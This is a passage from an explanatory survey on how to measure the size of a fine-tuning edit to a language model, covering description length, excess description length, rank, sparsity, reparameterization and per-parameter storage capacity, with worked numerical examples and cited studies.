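| Mathematics | 7,726 | 456,285 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 3,426 | 504,885 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 | 438,908 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 7,987 | 2,544,390 | 6.0 |

The last column uses the formula with 95 percent confidence and 64 answers per problem, plus 2.2 points because they estimated training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems. It matches their report that the guaranteed accuracies were 6 to 11 percent below the students' measured accuracies. The guaranteed accuracies were also 9 to 51 percent above the base model's. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' performance. For a 48-million-bit adapter trained on the same mathematics problems, the formula would subtract more than 600 points, so it would not guarantee any accuracy.

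This is a roundabout way to estimate accuracy, since testing on a few thousand fresh problems would give a tighter guarantee for an edit of any size. More interestingly, the mathematics student cannot have memorized its training answers, because 7,726 bits is less than a fiftieth of a bit per problem. This reasoning assumes that the base model was fixed independently of the training problems. But many of those problems come from public collections older than Qwen3.5, and if its pre-training included them, the receiver may already have had some of the answers.

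### The shortest program that reaches a score

The sender could transmit instructions other than weight edits, and the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for could contain any kind of instruction. Before adaptation, their three pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent, and one of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4 percent. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

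The shortest programs mostly contained prompts and changed no weights. Medium-length programs contained compressed training examples and repeated the fine-tuning, and the longest contained trained adapters or weights. The prompt can be very short because the base model serves as the decompressor, and text that it predicts well takes few bits to store. A script for prompting takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, the prompt adds only about 650 bits.

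High scores sometimes needed much longer programs. The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only at around 50 billion bits, about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. So the figure of "a few kilobytes" applies to particular points on the curve of program length against performance, not to mathematics in general.

### Why every figure is an upper bound

Like other minimal footprints, these program lengths are upper bounds, and no general procedure can find the true minimum. Suppose a procedure could compute the length of the shortest description of any string of bits. A small program could then use it to go through strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, and much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Printing one particular string is a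 special case of a task, so the same limit applies to task complexity.

Trying every program in order of length doesn't help, because some never stop and no general test can identify them all. Shaw and colleagues point out that the minimum becomes computable if running time and memory are limited, and that this limited minimum falls toward the true value as the limits rise. But there are 2^4,358 possible programs of 4,358 bits, far too many to try.

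The shortest length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, which is negligible for a gigabyte but can exceed the whole length of a 208-bit edit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count Python's libraries as part of the machine, and acknowledge that someone could exploit this by hiding a solution in a library.

Networks small enough to search thoroughly provide some evidence of how loose such bounds can be. Abudy and colleagues built a network by hand that correctly predicts the next symbol in nested addition formulas, and describing it took 967 bits in their encoding. A search that rewarded short descriptions found a 431-bit network that predicted equally well, so the description of the hand-built network was more than twice as long as necessary.

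## How many bits does a model absorb while it learns the behavior?

A sender can transmit the training examples instead of the weight change, and use the model to compress them. As training improves the model's predictions, each new label tends to take fewer bits. Adding up these bits during training is also a way to estimate how much the model learned.

### Loss as a codelength

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for an input x and a label y is −log p(y | x). With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits an ideal code needs to send the label to someone who has the same model. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. If the label is a long answer, its codelength is the sum of its tokens' codelengths. Fractional bits are meaningful because a code for a whole sequence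 of labels wastes at most one bit in total.

### Sending labels instead of weights

The prequential code uses this fact to send a trained model without sending any weights. As in the two-part code, only the sender has the labels. Both sides have the base model and have agreed on every detail of training, including the optimizer, the order of the examples and the random seed.

1. Both run the current model on the next input and get the same probabilities for its label.
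2. The sender encodes the true label using those probabilities.
3. The receiver decodes it.
4. Both make the same training update, so their models stay identical.

After the last label, the receiver has the sender's fine-tuned model. Further passes through the data take no extra bits, because the receiver already has the labels. With ℓ for the loss in bits and θ_{i−1} for the weights just before the update on example i, the whole message takes

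L_preq = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i),

which is the area under the training-loss curve during the first pass.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed how short this message can be. Sending the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits without a model. It took 4,100 bits with the prequential code and a convolutional network, which reached 99.5 percent accuracy. Writing down the 290 numbers of Li and colleagues' intrinsic dimension at 32 bits each takes 9,280 bits. That total doesn't include the bits needed to send the labels, and the network it describes has only 90 percent accuracy.

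Blier and Ollivier also suggested separating the model from the data by subtracting the final model's loss on the labels from the labels' prequential codelength. They interpreted the difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. The codelength is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who doesn't know the trained weights, and the loss is the number needed if the receiver knows them.

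### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues changed what is subtracted. Their excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = L_preq − n · L_test(θ*),

where n is the number of training examples and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same distribution. Suppose five training examples have losses of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
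|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the update | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Final test loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Excess | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The labels took 7 bits to send. Five new labels would take the final model 2.5 bits, so the EDL is 4.5 bits.

EDL is a practical version of surplus description length, which *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduced for comparing ways of representing data. Surplus description length subtracts the part of the labels that no model could predict, and sums over an infinite stream of examples so it doesn't depend on dataset size. Since the unpredictable part is usually unknown, the experimenter can choose a tolerable loss instead. EDL needs only a training log and a test set, but it depends on dataset size.

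The result depends on what you subtract, even for the same five losses. The second and third rows below assume a training loss of 0.1 and a lowest achievable loss of 0.3.

| Measure | Loss subtracted for each example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | Final model's loss on new examples (0.5) | 4.5 bits |
| Regret, as in Blier and Ollivier | Final model's loss on the training examples (0.1) | 6.5 bits |
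| Surplus description length, over these five examples | Lowest achievable loss (0.3) | 5.5 bits |

Regret is 2 bits higher than EDL here because the final model predicts its training labels better than new ones. EDL excludes that advantage, so it estimates only what carries over to new examples.

### What makes EDL large or small

If labels are random, nothing the model learns from them carries over to new examples, so EDL should be near zero. With ten equally likely labels, each new one takes about 3.32 bits to encode both before and after training. Blier and Ollivier prove that no code can do much better, because the chance that random labels allow a saving of more than 11 bits on the whole set is less than one in a thousand. A network can still memorize all of them, so EDL does not measure how much the weights store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures that for adapters.

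The result for random labels also assumes that the model's predictions on new inputs stay close to uniform. A model that memorizes random labels may become overconfident on new inputs, which would raise its test loss. If the first pass averaged 3.4 bits per label and the test loss ended at 5 bits per label, the EDL for 1,000 examples would be −1,600 bits.

The training algorithm can matter as much as the data. Suppose a lower learning rate changed the five losses to 3, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2 and 2, and further passes still brought the test loss down to 0.5. The EDL would be 12.5 − 2.5 = 10 bits, more than twice as high for the same data and final test loss. If training instead stopped after one pass with a test loss of 1.8, the EDL would be 3.5 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because some procedures extract information less efficiently than others. But it is a serious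 limitation for measuring a footprint, because two runs can produce equally good models with very different EDLs. Comparisons therefore need a fixed training procedure.

Overfitting the first few examples can also add many bits to a large network's total. In one of Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers, each new label took fewer bits than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but the cumulative total fell below that of guessing only after 5,000.

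Each example adds its own loss minus the final test loss to the EDL, so it can add at most its label's codelength. A single example can still improve the model a lot. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two interpretations of a task, which give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question. The first label takes 1 bit to encode and settles which interpretation is right, so later labels take none. Accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent, and the EDL is 1 bit however many examples there are.

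A yes-or-no label can carry more than 1 bit if it is surprising. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules and only one of them predicts "yes", a "yes" carries 10 bits and identifies the rule. But the model gives that answer a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and under the model's own probabilities a label carries at most 1 bit on average. Donoway and colleagues assume in their formal result that only one rule fits the label and that the rules are divided equally among the possible labels. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many labels as rules.

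Learning the format of an answer can create an early spike in EDL per example. Suppose the wording around an answer takes 20 bits to encode in the first example, 10 in the second and none afterwards, while the answer itself always takes 7 bits because the model never learns the task. The EDL is 30 bits, or 15 per example after two examples and 0.3 after a hundred, and all of it comes from learning the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format separately.

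If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs, learning it lowers the average test loss by πΔ. A behavior with a rare trigger might save 5 bits on one input in a thousand, which lowers the average by only 0.005 bits. Donoway and colleagues conclude that the rule's contribution to EDL is also proportional to π. At a fixed dataset size, this is true if the average excess loss on the relevant inputs is the same for every π, but that average falls as the model sees more of them. If the model learns the rule from the first relevant example, the rule eventually adds about 5 bits to the total EDL however rare it is, though a smaller π means that more training examples are needed before those bits appear.

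### Which of these relations are bounds?

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average under three assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Each training update, on average, leaves the loss on new data no higher than before.

Selecting unusual examples for training breaks the first two, because the training and test examples then come from different distributions. The third fails if the learning rate is too high or if training continues until the model overfits. Even when all three hold, a single measurement can be negative by chance.

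Some of the other relations in their paper are identities, which hold by definition and guarantee nothing about new data. One is that the prequential codelength equals the loss of any fixed model plus the regret relative to that model. Another, under the heading "Generalization Bound", is

L(θ0) − L(θ*) = (L(θ0) − L̄) + EDL/n,

where L is the expected loss on new data, L̄ is its average during the first pass, and EDL also stands for its expected value. If the five losses in the earlier example equal the expected ones, this gives 3 − 0.5 = (3 − 1.4) + 0.9. Calculating EDL already requires the test loss, so the equation cannot predict it.

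If updates help on average, L(θ0) − L̄ is at least zero, so EDL per example is at most the total improvement in loss (here 0.9 of 2.5 bits). This makes it a lower bound on the total improvement, whereas Donoway and colleagues call EDL an upper bound on the improvement. EDL also cannot exceed surplus description length, because the difference between them is exactly n times the gap between the final test loss and the lowest achievable loss, and that gap cannot be negative.

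This applies only to supervised fine-tuning, where there are labels to send. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work, so EDL cannot yet be compared with the 208 bits of Morris and colleagues' smallest adapter, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

### Is the difference a description of the model?

In the example, the receiver obtains the trained model from a 7-bit message, and the protocol has no way to send it in 4.5 bits. In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues make this objection to subtracting the final model's loss on the training data. They call the result a non-rigorous estimate of the model's compressed size, because it comes with no way to compress and decompress the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), among other papers, uses such an estimate, treating the area between the loss curve and its final level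 as the model's description length.

Qiu and colleagues offer an actual code for generative models, in which a "student" model trains on data that it generates itself:

1. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to draw the same list of samples from the current student.
2. The sender, who also has a stronger "teacher" model, picks one of them by a rule that makes the choice equivalent to a random draw from the teacher.
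3. The sender transmits the position of that sample in the list. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities.
4. Both train the student on the sample and repeat.

Where the two models agree, the message is very short, even if the text is unpredictable. The receiver gets a model that approximates the teacher, often from a message orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code. The subtraction removes much of the prequential code's extra length, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that the resulting estimate was still typically several times larger than the requential one. EDL may therefore also overstate how many bits are needed to describe what a model learned, although these comparisons did not use EDL.

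Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make Blier and Ollivier's interpretation more precise with a theorem about regret. Let X and Y be the training inputs and labels, θ the final weights, and H the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. Under a condition on the final model, they prove that

average regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y).

H(θ | X) is the uncertainty about the final weights for someone who knows the inputs and the training procedure but not the labels. H(θ | X, Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the labels are also known, which comes from random choices during training. It is zero if the seed is fixed. Otherwise, the description length excludes the bits used for random choices, because a receiver could recover those bits.

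This kind of description length can be far smaller than the size of the file that stores the weights, because it assumes a code that gives short names to the weights that training is likely to produce from these inputs. If training could end in 1,024 equally likely ways, naming one of them would take 10 bits, even for a network with billions of weights. No one can write down this code for a real network, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible outcome of training.

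The condition is that the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer for them from the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues say it fails when a model underfits, or when it memorizes so strongly that its weights nearly identify the labels. It may fail quite often in runs with a fixed seed, since changing one label will usually change some of the stored weights. The bound would then be off by at most the final model's total loss on the training labels. But if the weights do identify the labels, the description length is the information in the labels.

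Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because regret equals EDL plus n times that gap. The theorem gives no bound in terms of EDL, which is smaller than regret whenever the test loss is higher than the training loss.

### Elicitation and teaching

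Although EDL is not an exact size for the edit, it can still help distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to predict how the two should differ. Suppose a task involves 100 separate facts, each example shows one at random, and knowing a fact saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. For K facts, a saving of Δ bits and u = n/K, the expected EDL is about

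KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

| Training examples | Total EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 179 | 53 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0.10 bits |

At first, each new fact rarely helps with the test set, so only a little of what the model sees counts as generalizable. EDL per example peaks when the model has seen about 83 of the 100 facts, then falls as examples repeat. In elicitation, by contrast, the first few examples show the model which of its existing abilities to use, so EDL per example should fall from the start.

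*Bits That Count*, the companion paper presented at ICML 2026, tested this on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion). As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* had earlier found that training a handful of random parameters can close much of the performance gap.

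The shape of the curve is not enough to distinguish elicitation from teaching. EDL per example also falls while a model learns a format, and after it has learned most of what a new task requires. An experimenter who scores whole answers or tests only large datasets could therefore mistake teaching for elicitation.

In a more direct test, the researchers first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured EDL on the target task. The task's curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than the curves alone because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand.

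Donoway and colleagues also used EDL to predict when a LoRA adapter would fall behind full fine-tuning. They put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation and at 1 bit or more for teaching. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, that is 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and at least 3 million for teaching.

Adapters fall behind at a lower threshold in elicitation, which is surprising because a parameter should be able to hold just as many bits in either case. This may be because elicitation leaves little to absorb, so EDL per parameter is still low when performance levels off. The thresholds would then reflect both how much the task requires and how much the adapter can hold. Donoway and colleagues treat the thresholds as empirical observations and leave their theoretical basis open.

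## Why do the four metrics disagree about the same change?

Most of the comparisons so far come from different models and training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the metrics themselves. This is easier to see with five different edits to a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

### Five edits to one matrix

- **Diagonal edit.** Add 0.01 to every entry on the diagonal.
- **Two-vector edit.** Add the product of one column and one row, neither of which contains a zero.
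- **Single-entry edit.** Change one entry and leave the rest alone.
- **Seeded noise.** Add noise to every entry, using a program that generates it from a 64-bit seed, and multiply it by a chosen scale.
- **Physical noise.** Add the same kind of noise, but from a physical source such as radioactive decay, recorded at 16 bits per entry.

| Edit | Changed entries | Rank | Free numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
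| Diagonal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 16 |
| Two-vector | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,999 | 31,984 |
| Single-entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| Seeded noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 |
| Physical noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

The free numbers are the ones you can adjust after choosing the kind of edit and its position or seed. The two-vector edit has 1,999 free numbers rather than 2,000, because doubling the column and halving the row gives the same product. Each free number takes 16 bits, a position takes 20 and a seed takes 64. These counts exclude the original matrix and the kind of edit, because the receiver already has that information.

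The diagonal edit changes a thousandth as many entries as the two-vector edit, but its rank is a thousand times higher. The single-entry edit changes a thousandth as many entries as the diagonal edit, but takes more than twice as many bits to send because the message has to include the entry's position. The seeded noise has a thousand times the rank of the two-vector edit, but takes 1/400 as many bits to send.

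The two noise edits have the same count and rank, and nearly the same singular values, but their description lengths differ by a factor of 200,000. If every value of the physical noise is equally likely, a code fixed in advance has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of saving even 20 bits. The seeded noise has a short description, but someone with only the finished matrix would have no practical way to find it. A standard compression program would produce a file of about 16 million bits for each.

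Random-subspace dimension does not distinguish the five edits. A random subspace almost never contains a particular point unless it fills the whole space, so reproducing any of these edits exactly would take a million trainable numbers. Intrinsic dimension is low only when many different edits are acceptable, so it describes the set of acceptable edits rather than any single edit.

Edits like the seeded noise can be useful in real models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed language models to

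θ′ = θ0 + σ ε(s),

where ε(s) is Gaussian noise generated from a seed s and σ is its scale. Some of these random edits improved performance on particular tasks, and the share that did so rose with model size. At the scale they used to measure this, 0.001, the noise would change about 95 percent of bfloat16 weights near 0.02. In one experiment they tried 5,000 random edits. Naming one edit from an agreed list of 5,000 takes only 13 bits, although it changes nearly every weight in the model.

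However, the improvement may not depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar gains from freezing the model and adding a fixed random bias to its next-token scores. Both methods select the random variants that do best on a small set of examples and combine their answers by voting.

At each training step, evolution strategies use seeds to generate many random changes to the weights, then move the model toward the changes that earned higher rewards. *DART-ES* (2026) stores only the seeds and rewards, and regenerates the random changes when needed. A run of 300 steps with 30 random changes per step would produce 9,000 rewards, or 144,000 bits at 16 bits each. Together with the seeds, these rewards are enough to reconstruct a change to billions of weights.

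### The relations that always hold

Suppose an edit to a matrix with m rows and n columns changes k entries and has rank r.

- **Rank cannot exceed the number of changed entries**, so r ≤ k. Each changed entry is a rank-1 matrix by itself, and adding k such matrices gives a rank of at most k.
- **A rank-r change has r(m + n − r) free numbers.** A LoRA adapter BA has r(m + n), but r² of them are redundant, because multiplying B by any invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse gives the same product. For the example matrix this gives 1,999 free numbers at rank 1 and a million at rank 1,000, where there is no restriction left.
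- **An edit with d free numbers at b bits each takes at most db bits**, plus the bits that specify the kind of edit and any discrete choices.

The last relation sets only an upper limit on the number of bits. For example, adding 0.01 to every entry changes a million entries, but describing that change takes only 16 bits.

Sparsity and low rank partly conflict. A rank-1 change is the product of a column and a row. If the column has p non-zero entries and the row has q, the product has pq, so the change is sparse only if at least one of the two is mostly zeros. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) states this conflict as an uncertainty principle relating the positions of a matrix's non-zero entries to its row and column spaces. A change can still be both sparse and low-rank, as the single-entry edit is. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) separates a matrix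 into a sparse part and a low-rank part, and it has to assume that the low-rank part is spread out because otherwise the answer would not be unique. Sparsity also doesn't produce low rank. *GeoRA* (2026) found that the singular values of sparse random noise fall off almost exactly as those of dense random noise do.

Beyond these limits, the metrics need not order edits by size in the same way. An edit that is smaller than another by count may be larger by rank or by bits.

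### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreements arise because one figure describes the realized change, meaning everything training did to the weights, and the other describes the minimal change that produces the behavior. Suppose training makes the single-entry edit, which produces the behavior, and also adds the physical noise, which the network ignores. The realized change then has a million entries, has rank 1,000 and takes about 16 million bits to describe, while the minimal one has a single entry and takes 36 bits. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found something similar in language models, where evolution strategies and GRPO reached the same accuracy but their weight changes were nearly orthogonal and differed in norm by orders of magnitude. It attributes this to a random walk. Noise from evolution strategies accumulates in directions that don't matter for the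 task, and its squared norm grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the part of the change that helps with the task stays small.

Thresholds are another source of disagreement, because a cutoff for counting applies to entries and a cutoff for rank applies to singular values. This table has rank 1:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Treating every entry below 3 as zero lowers the count from nine to six but raises the rank from 1 to 3.

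Two updates with the same number of bits can have different numbers of trained parameters, because parameters can be stored at different precisions. For updates smaller than a kilobyte, Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit parameters than from 16-bit parameters at the same total size, even though the 32-bit updates had half as many parameters.

Finally, description length depends on the code and on what the receiver already has. For example, the programming edit of Zhu, Alur and Kang takes 3,426 bits with a code that adapts to how often each value occurs, but 12,036 bits with a fixed three bits per number. The difference is so large because more than 80 percent of the numbers share one value near zero.

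A receiver could have early checkpoints from the training run as well as the base model. Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction of the weight change evolved almost linearly during reinforcement learning. They extrapolated from the early part of a run and kept more than 96 percent of the final reasoning performance while training up to 2.5 times faster. A receiver with those checkpoints and the extrapolation rule would need very few additional bits to reconstruct a nearly equivalent model.

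### Rewriting the network without changing its function

The choice of coordinates also affects the metrics. Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so one can rewrite the base and fine-tuned models in the same way without changing their behavior, then measure the difference again. Any change in the result comes from the choice of coordinates.

**Permuting units.** When two layers compute W2 φ(W1 x), and φ acts on each hidden unit separately, reordering the units reorders the rows of W1 and the columns of W2 without changing the output. The count, rank and singular values of the weight change stay the same, but its description can get longer. If the diagonal edit applies to W1, shuffling 1,000 hidden units scatters its entries, leaving one in each row and column. Specifying the shuffle takes up to log2(1,000!) bits, or about 8,529, unless the receiver already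 knows it.

Reordering the hidden units in only one of the two models gives a misleading footprint. If the weight matrices into and out of the hidden layer are each 1,000 by 1,000, swapping two units in the fine-tuned model changes about 4,000 weights and adds a rank-1 change to each matrix, but has no effect on the output. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the base model's ordering, so this is mainly a problem when comparing networks trained separately.

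**Rotating hidden coordinates.** In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each block reads a list of numbers and adds its result to that list. One can rotate the list without changing the model's output if every matrix that reads it undoes the rotation and every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to make models easier to run with 4-bit numbers. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that one can combine such a rotation with a reordering of the hidden units.

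The rotation must be compatible with the normalization steps between blocks. RMSNorm divides the list by a measure of its length, which a rotation preserves, although any learned scales must first be moved into the neighboring matrices. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which a rotation can change. *KroQuant* (2026) applied a random rotation to 64 coordinates and found a largest error of 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, compared with errors of around 1 for LayerNorm and four other methods. Models with LayerNorm can still be rotated if they are first converted to an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

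Rotating a matrix's outputs turns the single-entry edit into a column of 1,000 changed entries. Rotating its inputs as well gives a two-vector edit with a million changed entries. Conversely, a suitable pair of rotations turns any two-vector edit into a single-entry edit. The fewest changed entries that any pair of rotations can give is the edit's rank, reached by lining up the coordinates with the singular directions. Rotations change neither the rank nor the singular values.

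The random-subspace dimension doesn't change either. A rotation preserves lengths and angles in weight space, and Gaussian random patterns are equally likely in every orientation. The rotated model is therefore as likely as the original to succeed with d trainable numbers.

Description length depends on the encoding. Listing the changed entries takes 36 bits before a rotation of inputs and outputs and 16 million bits afterwards. The shortest description can grow by no more than the number of bits needed to specify the rotations. A seed and a short program may be enough to specify them, but an arbitrary rotation of 1,000 coordinates has 499,500 free parameters, which take about 8 million bits at 16 bits each.

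In a network whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. The weights (αW1, W2/α) therefore compute the same function as (W1, W2). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this to show that the usual measures of how flat the loss is around a solution can take very different values for the same function. The value and output matrices in a transformer's attention layers can be rescaled in the same way, because the computation between them only takes weighted averages of the values.

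The exact count and exact rank stay the same in exact arithmetic, but a count with a tolerance and the stable rank can change. Suppose fine-tuning changes weights in both layers by 0.00005. With α = 10, the changes become 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.000005 in the second, so a tolerance of 0.00001 no longer counts the second layer as changed. Each unit can also have its own factor. If the diagonal edit applies to W1 and one unit's factor is 100 while the others are 1, the exact rank is still 1,000 but the stable rank falls from 1,000 to 1.1.

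Random-subspace dimension can change too. Relative to the weights, random patterns of a given size become ten times weaker in the first layer and ten times stronger in the second, which helps or hurts depending on which layer matters more. TinyLoRA avoids this when all the weights in a layer are multiplied by the same factor, because its patterns include the base matrix's singular values and so scale with the weights. The description grows only by the few bits needed to specify the factor.

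| Measure | Permuting units | Rotating coordinates | Rescaling layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact changed-parameter count | Same | Can change greatly | Same |
| Count with a fixed tolerance | Same | Can change greatly | Can change |
| Exact rank | Same | Same | Same |
| Stable rank | Same | Same | Can change if factors differ by unit |
| Random-subspace dimension | Same | Same | Can change |
| Shortest description | Changes by at most the bits for the shuffle | Changes by at most the bits for the rotation | Changes by at most the bits for the factors |

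The table assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding the rewritten weights to bfloat16 adds errors that affect the exact count and the exact rank.

### Rotating a model before training

Zhu and colleagues used such rewritings to find out why separate reinforcement-learning runs change many of the same weights. Before training Qwen3-4B-Base, they rewrote two of its layers without changing what the model computed. In layer 25, they rotated the value and output matrices so that the rotations cancelled. In layer 20, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

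They then compared the positions that changed in an ordinary run with those that changed in a second ordinary run and in a run from the rewritten model. The overlap with the rewritten model's run fell to the level expected by chance in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in the other layers.

The experiment shows that the function alone does not determine which positions change, since the same function led to different positions. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights determines where the changes occur, but the experiment does not isolate geometry as the cause. Reordering the heads would lower the overlap even if training changed the same heads, because their positions would be different. Rotation also mixes large weights with small ones, so it alters which changes bfloat16 rounding can hide.

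The optimizer also matters, because rotating the coordinates changes the path Adam takes. One could separate these explanations by training with 32-bit numbers and undoing the rotation before comparing the changes.

### How one training run can fit all four descriptions

A single change can be sparse, full-rank, adjustable with one number and possible to describe briefly. For example, training might add z times the outer product of the base matrix's strongest output and input directions, after which the software rounds the result to bfloat16. Whether an entry changes depends on the size of its weight and the size of the product at that position, so the changed positions look irregular. If 20 percent of the entries change, the change is sparse, and its irregular pattern can make it full-rank, but it can still be adjusted through z and described briefly given the base matrix.

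- The changed-parameter count is 200,000 out of a million, so the update is 80 percent sparse.
- The rank is almost certainly 1,000, because each row has around 200 irregularly placed changes.
- There is one free number, z.
- The description takes 16 bits, because the receiver can compute both directions from the base matrix, add the product and apply the same rounding.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't restrict its updates in this way, so its exact weight changes are unlikely to have such short descriptions. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the actual weight changes from this kind of training and found them sparse and nearly full-rank. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky needed about 140 megabytes to send the exact changes from a single update.

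Morris and colleagues report the size of a different edit, 13 numbers stored in 26 bytes, that was enough to produce most of the improvement on grade-school mathematics. A training run can therefore make a large, irregular change to the weights even though a tiny edit to the same base model would produce much of the same behavior.

If the training software is fully reproducible, even the exact change may have a fairly short description, because the receiver could use the code, the problems and the random seed to rerun the training from the base model.

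## How many bits can a trained parameter store?

A parameter saved in bfloat16 takes up 16 bits, but training can't use all of them to store information about the data. Storage capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that a set of trainable parameters can hold. Researchers usually report it per parameter, and their results range from less than one bit to about four.

### Measuring storage with random tokens

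Ordinary text is poor material for this measurement. A model may predict a training sentence well because it stored the sentence, or because it learned the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out the second possibility by training on random tokens:

1. Draw sequences of 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704.
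2. Train a model on a set of these sequences.
3. Compute the codelength of each training sequence under the trained model. If it is 400 bits, the model has stored 304 bits of that sequence, since random tokens contain no pattern that could have shortened it.
4. Add up the stored bits, and repeat with larger sets until the total stops rising.

A model's capacity is the highest total number of bits it stores. GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, each trained for a million steps, had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store all of 1,000 sequences, but only about half the bits in 10,000.

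Switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit weights doubled the size of each number but raised the average measured capacity by only 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss settings of the weights that would store more.

### Two bits, and less than one

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured how much factual information models store. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. These choices carry 47.6 bits per person. For a million people with names drawn from 160 million possibilities, the names add about 7 bits per person, bringing the total to about 55 million bits. They estimated how much of this a model had stored by adding up its loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the wording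 around them.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. A million biographies would therefore need a model with about 27 million parameters. The figure depended heavily on training:

- Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 appearances of each fact in the training data. With 100 appearances, the capacity was about 1 bit.
- Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits lost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.
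- When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 appearances. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits are compatible because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts that a model can use to answer questions, and they leave out whatever the weights store about the language of the biographies.

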